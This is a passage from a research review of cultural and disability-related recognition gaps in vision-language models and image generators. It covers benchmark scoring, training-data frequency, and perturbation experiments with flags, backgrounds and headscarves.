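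Models can also score well by favoring positive answers. Al Nazi and colleagues used pictures from CulturalVQA, CVQA and a collection of emotional scenes to test whether models could infer what people were thinking and feeling. The best model scored 93.9%, but the researchers warn that this may be inflated because models tended to choose positive descriptions of people over negative ones. A model that assumes everyone at a ceremony is joyful and respectful will often be right, even if it doesn't recognize the ceremony.

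### Countries that contain many cultures

All these benchmarks sort their material by country, which hides minorities, as it did in the counts of training data, and can also make the answers unreliable. One question in CulturalVQA was what Nigerians call the object that people in a picture are beating. Annotators' answers included "Ìlù" (a type of drum in Yoruba culture), "Igba" (a type in Igbo culture) and "drums". A model that gives one of these names could be marked wrong if the annotators came from a different group.

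Awal and colleagues found that people's answers agreed with one another only 62% of the time for Nigeria and 56% for Rwanda, compared with more than 80% for Iran. GPT-4o scored 43% for Nigeria, 46% for Rwanda and 57% for Iran. Its score was lowest for Nigeria, but it was further behind people on Iran. The low scores for Nigeria and Rwanda partly reflect disagreement over the right answers.

Regional averages can be based on very few photographs. In GlobalRG's box-drawing task, five models averaged 64.6% on North America, 47.0% on Latin America and 44.5% on Europe. Most did even worse on East and Southeast Asia. But Canada is the only North American country in the task, so any comparison between North America and other regions depends on 26 photographs.

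Counting countries can also hide sameness in dress. In GlobalRG's other task, models search 3,000 photographs from 50 countries for words such as "wedding", "funeral" and "head coverings". Bhatia and colleagues measured how varied the top results were with

diversity = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log m,

where pᵢ is the share of the results from country i and m is the number of countries that appear. A score of 1 means an even spread. All seven models averaged above 0.9 for their top five pictures, yet the brides in the results mostly wore white dresses and the mourners black ones. The models had found Western-style clothes in many different countries. The formula is lenient, too: five pictures from only two countries, split three to two, score 0.97.

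### How newer models compare

Models have improved most clearly at naming well-known items. On CultureVerse's naming questions, GPT-4o scored 84.7%, while the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, scored 51.2%. The gap between languages has also narrowed. When CVQA's questions were in local languages instead of English, LLaVA-1.5's score fell by 14 points and GPT-4o's by one.

The gap between regions has narrowed in percentage points, but Africa's share of the errors has hardly changed. Across all of CultureVerse's questions, LLaVA-1.5 was 7.7 points less accurate on Africa than on the Americas, and GPT-4o was 2.2 points less accurate. GPT-4o made far fewer errors on every region, but both models made over a fifth more errors on Africa than on the Americas.

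How far commercial models lead open ones seems to depend on the task. On CulturalVQA in 2024, GPT-4o beat the best open model by 15 points on average and by almost 30 for Ethiopia. On NormViz, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B did about as well as GPT-5.2, though both did badly.

Models have improved more slowly at interpreting meaning. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4o by only about six points on NormViz. Models were still weakest on countries including India, Indonesia and Kenya, and they identified offensive behaviour less reliably than behaviour that follows local customs. Stronger models released since then may do better.

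Models still had difficulty naming less famous festivals in 2025. All nine models in the fire study, including three generations of Claude, scored 0% on Huobajie. The study is small, but it gives reason to doubt that models with a high average score on famous items will do as well on a minority's own festivals.

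## Studies that measure both the data and the errors

Nobody has published how many pictures of Huobajie were in the training data of the nine models in the fire-festival study, so it is unclear whether they failed to name the festival because such pictures were scarce. Some versions of CLIP, however, were trained on open web collections that anyone can search, so researchers can count how often an item appears there and test the model on it. Most of the evidence comes from these versions and from image generators trained on similar collections.

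### Canes, Braille displays and liquid level sensors

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) measured both the data and the errors for objects that blind and low-vision people use. They tested 25 versions of CLIP, trained on between 1.4 million and 3.8 billion image-text pairs. The test images were frames from ORBIT, a collection of phone videos that 67 blind and low-vision people took of their own belongings. The owners filmed each object alone ("clean") and among other things ("cluttered").

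Three annotators sorted ORBIT's 486 objects into 55 that help blind and low-vision people and 431 ordinary ones, such as keys and mugs. The assistive group includes guide canes, Braille displays and liquid level sensors, which warn that a cup is nearly full. It also includes spectacles, dog leads and inhalers, which have little to do with most users' identity. The sorting has a few mistakes. For example, the ordinary list includes a white cane, which could make the gap between the groups look slightly smaller than it is.

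For each assistive object, the researchers had CLIP classify 100 frames by choosing from 20 names: the object's own name and the names of 19 ordinary objects. A paired task did the same with an ordinary object as the target. They ran five such pairs for each of the 55 assistive objects, for a total of 27,500 frames per group. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

On clean frames, average accuracy was 41.8% for assistive objects and 58.9% for ordinary ones, a gap of 17.1 percentage points. On cluttered frames, it was 25.8% and 50.9%, a gap of 25.1 points. The 21.1-point gap that the paper reports is the mean of the two. Accuracy was even lower for the 42 objects that the annotators thought only blind and low-vision people use, at 36.5% on clean frames and 22.6% on cluttered ones.

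A missing label cannot explain the gap, because the right name was always on the list. Poor photography is not a good explanation either, at least for the clean frames. Massiceti and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each image flaw while holding the others constant. Bad lighting cut accuracy by 23 points on average, and blur cut it by 11. With the flaws held constant, accuracy was still 29 points lower for the objects that only blind and low-vision people use. Frames of those objects also had slightly fewer flaws than the rest.

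Versions of CLIP with more training data were more accurate on both groups, but the gap between the groups stayed about the same.

### How scarce were the objects?

Massiceti and colleagues then searched the captions of three open training collections. They extracted the noun phrases that named physical objects and looked in them for 222 names of assistive objects and 312 names of ordinary ones. In LAION-2B, which has about 2.3 billion captions, they counted 70,939 matches for the assistive names and 1,550,043 for the ordinary names. Per name, that is

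70,939 / 222 ≈ 320 and 1,550,043 / 312 ≈ 4,968,

so the ordinary names had about 15.5 times as many matches (the paper gives 15.6). The ratios for the other two collections were 16.8 and 16.5.

This figure depends heavily on the choice of names. The 15 names for spectacles supplied 68,169 of the 70,939 assistive matches, or 96%. They include "glass", "frame" and "optical", which also match wine glasses and picture frames. Without them, the ratio rises from 15.5 to about 370. Although these names supply most of the matches, spectacles account for only one of the 39 distinct assistive labels in the recognition test.

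Dividing by the number of names also lowers the average for assistive objects. Early searches found so few of them that the researchers gave each kind up to 16 names, compared with two for each kind of ordinary object. A phrase like "dogs tether" adds one to the divisor and almost nothing to the count. Dividing instead by the number of kinds (13 assistive and 110 ordinary) gives a ratio of only 2.6, or 61 if spectacles are excluded.

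The median is probably the fairest summary, because one huge group can't distort it. The median assistive kind is the guide cane, with 79 matches, while the median for ordinary kinds is about 4,700, or about 60 times as many.

The matches may not measure how often captions mention an object. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, which would be about 13 million captions in the 400-million-pair version. Massiceti and colleagues report 87,366 matches for "black" in that version. The most likely explanation is that they counted each distinct phrase once, so "black cat" added one to the total however many captions contained it. If so, the ratios compare numbers of distinct phrases, and the ratio of actual mentions is unknown.

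Assistive objects are almost certainly rarer in the captions than ordinary ones, though by how much is unclear. Some of the worst-recognised objects were also among the rarest. Braille readers had 8 matches in LAION-2B, liquid level sensors 5 and digital book readers 2. But some ordinary objects were similarly rare, such as phone chargers with 13 matches and police scanners with 2. If CLIP recognised those well, rarity could not fully explain its errors on assistive objects. The paper does not settle this, because it compares the two groups' averages and does not plot accuracy against the count for each object.

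### Five example pictures

The researchers also tried few-shot classification, using a method that ignores names altogether. CLIP's image encoder turns each of K example pictures of an object c into an embedding f(x), and the program averages them:

p_c = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_K)) / K.

This average is the object's prototype. The program computes one for every object on the list, then gives a new picture the label of the nearest prototype.

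In another experiment, they kept the names and added object descriptions written by GPT-4. They tried two ways of doing this, and the table shows the results of the better one.

| Method | Clean: assistive | Clean: ordinary | Gap | Cluttered: assistive | Cluttered: ordinary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| Names and descriptions | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
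| Five example pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

Five pictures nearly closed the gap on clean frames. The image encoder could evidently already tell these objects apart, and the main difficulty was matching the pictures to the names. The descriptions support this interpretation because they added only words and still cut the clean gap by more than half. The match could be weak because the names rarely appear in captions, which gives the model few chances to learn them. But uninformative names could have the same effect. One of the objects, a talking-book player, is called a "Victor Reader Stream", which gives no hint of what it looks like.

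The few-shot results may also overstate CLIP's ability. ORBIT's objects are individual belongings, so the example pictures probably showed the same cane as the test pictures, and recognising one particular cane is easier than recognising canes in general.

On cluttered frames, the gap stayed at 14 to 15 points even with 40 examples. A cluttered frame's embedding describes the whole scene, so a thin or folded cane may contribute little to it, but the paper reports no test of this. On clean frames, the few-shot gap was nine to ten times as large for models pretrained on fewer than 100 million pairs as for those pretrained on more than a billion.

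Massiceti and colleagues found similar gaps in systems that use CLIP as a component. OWL-ViT, which draws a box around a named object, detected 3 of 10 assistive objects in every frame tested, compared with 6 of 10 ordinary ones. DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022, drew the right object in 18 of 80 attempts for assistive objects and 74 of 80 for ordinary ones. It drew walking sticks for "guide cane" and books or rivers for "Victor Reader Stream".

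At least one newer model has the same weakness. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision recognised 25.3% of assistive objects in videos but 52.2% of general ones.

### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how accuracy changes as a concept becomes more common in the training data, which a comparison of two groups cannot show. The study covered 4,029 concepts, ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. They counted a training pair only if the caption named the concept and a tagging program also found it in the picture.

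Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency),

where b is the number of percentage points gained each time the examples increase tenfold. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore improves accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new pictures.

The table gives average accuracy for four of the CLIP models. The last column is the average rise per step from the 1–10 group to the 1,000–10,000 group.

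| Training collection | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M (smaller model) | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M (larger model) | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% | 5.9 |

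Across all ten models, accuracy rose by about 6 to 10.5 points for each tenfold increase in a concept's count. The LAION-400M models did surprisingly well on concepts with a count of zero. The counting method probably missed some examples, and a model can also get an answer right by ruling out the other names.

Udandarao and colleagues checked whether common concepts scored well only because the training data contained near-copies of the test pictures. They tested a model trained without the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets, and the trend remained. It also appeared in a model trained on 30 million synthetic pictures and captions with a very different mix of concepts. These checks make coincidence unlikely. A direct test of cause would change how often a single concept appears while keeping its name and appearance the same, and neither check does this.

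The straight lines also hide a lot of variation, because the researchers averaged many concepts together before plotting them. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) looked at the 29 ImageNet categories that appear in fewer than ten captions of YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on that collection was right at least half the time on 12 of them. "Potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever" each appear in one caption, but the model's accuracy was 72% on the first and 6% on the second. A potter's wheel looks like little else on ImageNet's list, which includes more than a hundred other dog breeds that the retriever could be confused with.

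### Is the deficit large enough to explain the gap?

The slopes can be used to check roughly whether scarcity alone explains the 17.1-point gap for assistive objects on clean frames. A 15.6-fold deficit is about 1.19 powers of ten (log₁₀ 15.6), so accuracy would have to rise by 17.1 / 1.19 ≈ 14 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, which is steeper than any of the ten published slopes. But the result depends on how the deficit is computed. The next table shows this for a slope of 6 points, close to those of the LAION-400M models.

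| Way of computing the deficit | Ratio | Powers of ten | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per kind of object | 2.6 | 0.41 | 2.5 points |
| Per name, as published | 15.6 | 1.19 | 7 points |
| Median kind | 60 | 1.78 | 11 points |
| Per name, without spectacles | 370 | 2.57 | 15 points |

Scarcity could therefore account for anything from a seventh of the gap on clean frames to nearly all of it. On cluttered frames, where the gap was 25.1 points, even the largest ratio would leave much of the gap unexplained. The comparison is also rough because the slopes come from tests with different lists of names, many much longer than 20, and because Massiceti and colleagues' averages include some very weak versions of CLIP.

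Massiceti and colleagues also compared words for colours with words for materials, since blind people often describe things by touch. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate with descriptions like "yellow mug" than with descriptions like "plastic cup", and colour words had about four times as many matches in the captions. This is equivalent to a gain of about 12 points for each tenfold increase in matches, again steeper than the published slopes. Some of the difference may be because plastic is harder to see than yellow.

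The logarithmic rule also helps explain why more training data did not narrow the gap. If a new collection has ten times as many pictures of everything, accuracy on guide canes and on mugs should rise by the same number of points. The ratio between the two groups was nearly the same in all three collections, so the scarcity explanation predicts a constant gap. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in different web collections were strongly correlated, even when the builders had used very different filters.

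However, the accuracy gap between rare and common categories sometimes shrinks. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, compared the rarest fifth of the categories in nine test sets with the other four-fifths. The gap was 13.2 points for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and 10.2 points for one trained on LAION-2B. This may be partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the common categories have less room to improve.

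Stronger models also lose less accuracy on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts they found. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. The best model, trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 83.4% and 71.9%. The drop from ImageNet overstates the effect of rarity, because many of the rare concepts are species, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, that would be hard to tell from their relatives no matter how many pictures of them were in the training data.

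### Dress, festivals and religious buildings

For dress and festivals, the closest evidence comes from image generators. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) chose 300 cultural items, including 50 each for fashion, celebrations and architecture. They counted how often each item's name appeared in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had image generators draw each item. Three people from the item's country then rated how likely the picture was to show that item. The table gives the rank correlation between caption count and rating, which is 1 if the items fall in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

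| Items | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Celebrations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Fashion | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Architecture | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

More common garments and celebrations tended to get better ratings. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks, and with 50 items the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57. Architecture, which includes religious buildings, shows almost no relationship between frequency and ratings. Rege and colleagues suspect this is because so many of the items are individual buildings with tiny counts, so their frequency varies little.

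The ratings were also noisy. On a related question, how well each picture reflected the country, one Norwegian rater gave full marks to a picture of fjords that was supposed to show a Hardangerbunad, a traditional costume. The rater noted that the picture had no costume in it. The developers of the two newer generators have not released their training data, so Rege and colleagues used the older model's captions as a stand-in for both.

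An image generator may fail at details of a garment that a recognition system doesn't need. For recognition, the closest thing to a count is Awal and colleagues' caption search, which found no simple match between scarcity and failure across broad categories such as food and clothing. Language models without vision show a clearer pattern. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) tested six on Bengali culture, including religion, and found that they answered more accurately about more popular terms.

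Newer vision-language models are hard to study in this way because their training data is not public. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used word counts from Google Books as a proxy for that data and found that models tended to be more accurate on emotions with more common names. The same method would work for the names of identity-linked items such as garments or festivals.

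Some customs combine familiar things, and a system may handle a combination that was absent from its training data. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures with such combinations of objects. They could accurately predict its performance from how often each object appeared separately in the training data. CLIP might therefore handle a photograph of a menorah in a hospital ward if that data included many menorahs and many wards. Naming a ceremony is harder, since a table with candles, bread and wine could be set for a Sabbath meal or an ordinary dinner.

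### Other possible causes

The name used for a category also affects accuracy. Parashar and colleagues replaced each category's name with its most common synonym in the training captions, so that "cash machine" became "ATM". Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on the rarest fifth of categories and by 2.1 on the rest, which narrowed the gap between them from 13.2 points to 10.9 with no change to the model or the pictures. About a sixth of the gap that had seemed due to rarity therefore came from the researchers' choice of names. For the same reason, a model could score lower on a test that uses the label "hanukkiah" than on one that uses "menorah".

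A name can also be common but ambiguous. Udandarao and colleagues noticed that accuracy sometimes dipped for the most frequent concepts, many of which have several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bridge". In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), a study of famous artworks and films, an image generator was better at recognising references whose titles were unlike other text in the data. A mezuzah, which has a distinctive name, might therefore be easier to learn than a priest's stole, even with the same number of pictures.

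An image recognition system might also call a less common garment by the name of a better-known one. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) found a similar mistake in language models, which often attributed one culture's garments to another when describing clothing. The more training documents about clothing a culture had, the more often the models misattributed its garments (a rank correlation of 0.76). If image systems behave the same way, their errors would depend on how often both the wrong name and the right name appear in the training data.

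Poor captions can make something look rarer in a dataset than it is. Udandarao and colleagues found that the picture and caption shared no concept in 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M and 5% of those in LAION-400M. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) warns that caption counts alone cannot show whether something is rare or people just seldom mention it.

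A scarcity of named examples probably contributes to the errors. The link between the two holds across thousands of concepts, several training collections and two kinds of model, and Mousavi and colleagues' experiment with drivers' glasses showed that leaving a group out of the data can create errors. But it is uncertain how much scarcity affects any one item, because scarce items often also look unusual, have obscure names or are badly captioned. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can describe an item correctly in words but fail to recognise it in a picture.

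Researchers could test the effect of frequency directly by training several copies of one model on data that differs only in the number of captioned menorah images, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and then testing every copy on the same photographs. The rise in accuracy as the number of images grows would measure the effect, since the menorah's name and appearance would stay the same. Repeating the test with saris or guide canes would show whether the size of the effect varies by item.

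## Isolating the effect of dress, devices and setting

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still use perturbation, which means changing only one element of a photograph, such as a headscarf, a white cane or the building in the background. This can show which part of the picture causes an error, but not whether the error comes from the training data.

Suppose a system tags all 1,000 women in a set of photographs "person". A researcher uses editing software to add a headscarf to each picture, and 40 of them lose the tag. Two more edits help to separate the effect of the headscarf from that of editing flaws, such as a blurred face. The results here are invented:

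| Edit | Pictures that lose the "person" tag |
|---|---|
| Software redraws the picture and adds nothing | 15 |
| Software adds a woollen hat | 35 |
| Software adds a headscarf | 40 |

About 15 of the losses are probably due to the software, and another 20 to covering the head with anything. Only about five seem specific to headscarves.

Assistive devices can be harder to test this way. Software can add a white cane to a picture of a standing man without changing anything else about him, but putting him in a wheelchair means making him sit, which changes his height, his posture and how much of his body is visible. A picture of him in an ordinary chair would be a better comparison than the original picture of him standing.

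### Flags and landmarks

Some experiments keep the item the same and change its surroundings. For *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of 181 dishes, 38 traditional garments and 24 musical instruments. They paired each item with one from another country, then added that country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both.

The researchers pasted a small picture into a corner of the photograph, at most a fifth of its width or height. They also had Google's image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, redraw the item in a new scene containing the flag or landmark. The two methods produced 5,208 edited pictures. The models had to name each item and its country of origin.

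The researchers tested 14 model set-ups from five families. The table shows how often some of these set-ups named the item correctly when the flag or landmark came from a nearby country.

| Model | Original photo | Pasted landmark | Pasted flag | New scene with landmark | New scene with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 54.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 (highest setting) | 57.6% | 53.1% | 47.9% | 49.8% | 39.8% |
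| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% | 49.3% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 42.0% | 38.4% | 26.1% | 32.2% | 23.2% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 19.8% | 20.9% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 9.0% |

Flags misled all of these models more than landmarks did. Across all tests, new scenes lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average, and pasted pictures by about 8.

The models' answers about the country of origin changed even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 65.4% of the original photographs, but for only 24.2% of the new scenes with a nearby country's flag. In 85.6% of its wrong answers on those scenes, it named the flag's country, so it chose that country for about 65% of all the new scenes.

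Gemini's written reasoning includes two wrong answers about clothes. For a garment with wide sleeves and embroidery, it leaned towards the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. For a white blouse with red and black embroidery, it treated a Romanian flag and Bucharest's Palace of the Parliament as proof that the blouse was Romanian.

Some of these mistakes are reasonable, since a person who had never seen the garment might also read a small flag in the corner of the photograph as a label. The drop in correct names is more worrying, because a model that recognised a garment by its cut and embroidery should not rename it because of a flag.

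Irawan and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting models reason longer, but their detailed results suggest that it helped GPT-5. When they pasted in a nearby country's flag, GPT-5's accuracy in identifying the country fell by 17 points at the high reasoning setting and by 28 at the minimal one. Telling a model to judge the object and ignore its surroundings sometimes helped, but in one case involving a garment it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

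The larger drop for new scenes may not be entirely due to the flags and landmarks. At the high setting, GPT-5 gave the right country for 66.4% of pictures with a pasted landmark from a distant country, and for 53.1% when the landmark was part of a new scene. Accuracy was therefore 13 points lower in new scenes, but GPT-5 named the landmark's country only about 5 points more often, in 8% of pictures instead of 3%. Most of the additional errors named other countries. The generator may have drawn the item less accurately, or the new scene may have removed useful clues in the original background. Redrawing each item in a plain scene, with no flag or landmark, would help to measure these effects.

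The experiment provides less evidence about dress than about food, because only 16% of the items are garments and the researchers do not report accuracy on garments separately. Before making the new scenes, they used software to remove the wearer's body to protect privacy. The models were therefore tested on clothes with no one in them, and the researchers rated these pictures the least realistic of the three kinds.

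### Dishes in foreign settings

In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on food alone. They cut out photographs of 247 dishes from 30 countries and put each dish on a plain white background. They used image-editing models to place every dish in front of 50 street scenes and landmarks from five continents. In other pictures they put a second dish beside the first, with or without a scene behind them. People checked the pictures and had the software redo the bad ones.

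The tests covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight open models. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points on the name of the dish and by 1 to 14 points on its country, depending on the kind of picture. Backgrounds lowered accuracy more than a second dish did. On average, 15% of the models' answers about the country switched to the country of the added dish or background, and another 12% switched to a different country on the same continent.

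This study has two checks that the flag experiment lacks. In the first, the researchers added an apple, a car, a pair of scissors or a teddy bear instead of something tied to a culture. Gemini's accuracy was generally similar or higher with these objects, which suggests that clutter alone does not explain the errors. But all the neutral additions were objects, so the check is weaker for backgrounds, where the effect was largest.

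The other check used 100 real photographs of dishes served together. Models did better on a dish beside food from the same country than on the same dish cropped out by itself, and worse when the other food came from another country. Editing faults can't explain that result, although cropping may have removed other clues.

In Irawan and colleagues' experiment, flags and landmarks from nearby countries reduced performance more than those from distant ones. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, with the lowest accuracy when the dish and the addition came from different continents. A model may ignore a distant country's flag because it is so implausible, while a street scene could mislead the model, perhaps by making a dish look like local food. Neither study tests this explanation.

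If setting affects the recognition of garments as it does dishes, a model might recognise a sari at a wedding in Delhi but fail to recognise the same sari in front of the Eiffel Tower. That would matter most for migrants and minorities, who often wear traditional clothes in places that models associate with other people. Kim and colleagues leave clothing and festivals to later work.

### People in places of worship

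A background can also change a model's output about a person. *Cultural counterfactuals*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a set of nearly 60,000 images in which the same generated person appears in different places. About half of the images show places of worship from six religions: Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Shinto, Hinduism and Buddhism. The rest show settings from eight countries, or housing at three income levels, from slums to bungalows.

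The places come from real photographs with nobody in them. The team generated 7,200 pictures of people of various races, ages and genders, then used an editing model to insert these people into the scenes. This sometimes failed, for instance when the person hid the part of the building that made it recognisable.

Two filters removed most of the failures. The first used CLIP to compare each result with its two sources, and rejected it if the similarity was below 0.75 for the place or 0.85 for the person. The second cut the person out again, prompted Qwen2.5-VL 32B to identify the setting, and rejected the picture if the model misidentified it. The software retried failed pictures up to 25 times in each of five rounds, with a new photograph of the setting in later rounds. People also reviewed random samples of 100 images.

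The second filter probably makes the places look more typical than they are. It would likely reject a modest synagogue in a converted shop but keep one with a large Star of David over the door. The images are therefore a poor test of whether models recognise less typical places of worship. The filter may also have favoured one of the tested models, a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL, by keeping scenes that another model in its family recognised.

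Thoughtworks analysed more than nine million responses from five families of open models. One task was to suggest a salary for the person in the picture. For each setting c, the team averaged the deviation over all the sets of images S:

D_c = (1 / |S|) Σ (x̄ₛ − xₛ,c),

where xₛ,c is the salary suggested for the person in that setting and x̄ₛ is the average for the same person across all the settings. If a model suggests $48,000 for a woman outside a mosque and her average over the six places of worship is $50,000, her set adds $2,000 to the total for mosques. A positive result means that the setting lowers the suggested salary.

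Backgrounds affected the salaries and rents that models suggested, but the same background had different effects on different models. Toxic answers were concentrated on particular religions and on low-income settings. Some backgrounds also made models refuse to answer more often, which can hide bias because a refusal contains no insult to count.

These results do not completely isolate the effect of religion. A Shinto shrine also suggests Japan, and a Hindu temple may suggest India, where salaries are lower, so a model could be responding to the country. Comparing a mosque, a church and a temple in the same city would be a better test.

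A model that can't tell a synagogue from a town hall will probably treat the people outside them alike, so the model that is worst at recognizing settings could look like the fairest. Thoughtworks therefore first checks whether each model can identify the settings.

Other work suggests that settings matter. Zhao and Yamasaki (2025) tested closed commercial models on pairs of images that differed in one visual attribute irrelevant to the question. Changes to the environment or to people's social behaviour distorted the answers more than changes to demographic attributes.

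### Headscarves in ordinary photographs

Researchers can compare existing photographs of people who do and don't wear a particular item instead of editing pictures. This avoids bad edits, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set from Meta with 31,702 images and 49,551 annotated people. Annotators marked a headscarf on about 5% of these people, or more than 2,000. The team recorded headscarves because of an earlier finding that a model predicted "hijab" far more often for lighter-skinned faces than for darker-skinned ones. Nobody knew whether the people pictured were wearing hijabs, so it was unclear whether the model was biased.

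The paper breaks down how well models detect people by skin tone, perceived gender, age and hair type, but not by whether they wear a headscarf. The hair type results can't fill this gap because a scarf may hide the hair completely. The headscarf label also doesn't distinguish a hijab from a farmer's kerchief, and turbans have no label of their own.

The results for skin tone show how such a comparison could work. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, found 98.4% of the people with the lightest skin and 96.5% of those with the darkest when its boxes had to overlap the correct ones by at least half. When the required overlap was three-quarters, the figures were 85.0% and 80.4%. The detector found nearly everyone but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. A study of headscarves would need both overlap thresholds, because a detector might find a woman but leave her scarf outside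 the box.

FACET includes more than 2,000 headscarf wearers, which is enough to measure a fairly small gap in accuracy. With accuracy around 83%, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so a gap of 3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The headscarf might still not be the cause. If more of the wearers were working in fields, far from the camera, the detector might do worse on them for that reason. Researchers could compare wearers and non-wearers who have the same occupation and appear at a similar size and in similar light, though this would leave fewer people to compare.

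The same data includes one custom, prayer. CLIP correctly labelled praying people 8.8 points more often when annotators perceived them as male than as female. Headscarves could be part of the reason, but so could posture or the kind of worship.

### Why a clean comparison is hard

Even a perfect edit changes only one clue among many. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, a study of COCO and Open Images, found cues to perceived gender throughout the pictures, including in their average colours and people's poses. The same may be true of religion. Software that removes a woman's hijab still leaves her long sleeves, the other women in scarves and the Arabic shop sign behind her. A model that gives the same answer before and after the edit may still be using hijabs as a clue, because the remaining clues may be enough to produce that answer.

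Removing all of these cues makes a picture less realistic, and so does adding items carelessly. For example, a hijab on a woman in a sleeveless dress is an unusual combination, and a model might make a mistake because of the combination rather than the hijab.

Editing models also make mistakes. Kim and colleagues had to regenerate 109 of 295 pictures of single dishes because of faults such as a cropped or altered dish. Garments may be harder to edit, since a fold in the wrong place can turn one style of draping into another. The risk is probably greatest for rare items. Rege and colleagues found that image generators tended to draw less common garments worse, so a recognition system might fail on an edited picture because the editing model was trained on too few examples. The people who check the edits need to know the garment well enough to notice these mistakes.

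Smaller edits to real photographs avoid some of these problems. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a test that changes only the face and keeps the clothes and background. The outputs of five models still differed by race and gender, but the size of the differences varied a lot between tasks, such as choosing between two people or recommending a salary. Results for a headscarf could also vary by task, so testing only one task is not enough.

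The reverse edit, which keeps the face and changes the clothes, could help explain Shankar and colleagues' bridegroom results. The wrong labels in those results named clothes, but the saliency maps highlighted faces. If a classifier no longer labeled the same man "chain mail" when he appeared in a plain suit, his wedding clothes would be the likely cause of the error.

Researchers could also avoid editing software by photographing the same volunteers in one place, a few minutes apart, wearing a hijab, a turban, a woollen hat or nothing on their heads. The garments would be real and the lighting nearly constant. But many women who wear a hijab would not agree to be photographed without it, and volunteers who don't normally wear one might drape it differently. Comparing two head coverings, such as a hijab and a winter hood, would let more women who wear hijabs take part.

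## What users, communities and developers report

A benchmark can include only items that its builders know about or that their software has found. Users try image systems on whatever they own, wear or celebrate, so their reports can reveal items that no researcher had listed. These reports rarely show how often a system fails, because people tend to mention failures and nobody counts the successes.

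### Asking people what to test

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, asked 36 people with knowledge of South Asian cultures to help test image generators. Fifteen participants identified with Pakistan, 13 with India and eight with Bangladesh. About half were academics, and a quarter worked in cultural fields such as museums and the arts.

Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups. In the first, they discussed what makes a picture of their culture good or bad. They then filled in a survey, suggesting prompts and naming events, landmarks, artists and historical figures that would make good tests. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each one on two of four generators. In the second focus group, participants looked at four pictures for each of four or five prompts and said what the generators got right and wrong.

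Some pictures failed to show the subject. "Heer Ranjha" is a Punjabi love story, but the pictures showed only a man. One participant said he looked like a North Indian monarch, although Ranjha came from a farming family. The generators could imitate Monet and Picasso but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain.

Other pictures defaulted to a dominant culture. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, while most pictures of "Indian houses of worship" left out India's minority religions. Bangladeshi participants thought the saris looked Indian, and the pictures for Bangladeshi Language Day contained Hindi text.

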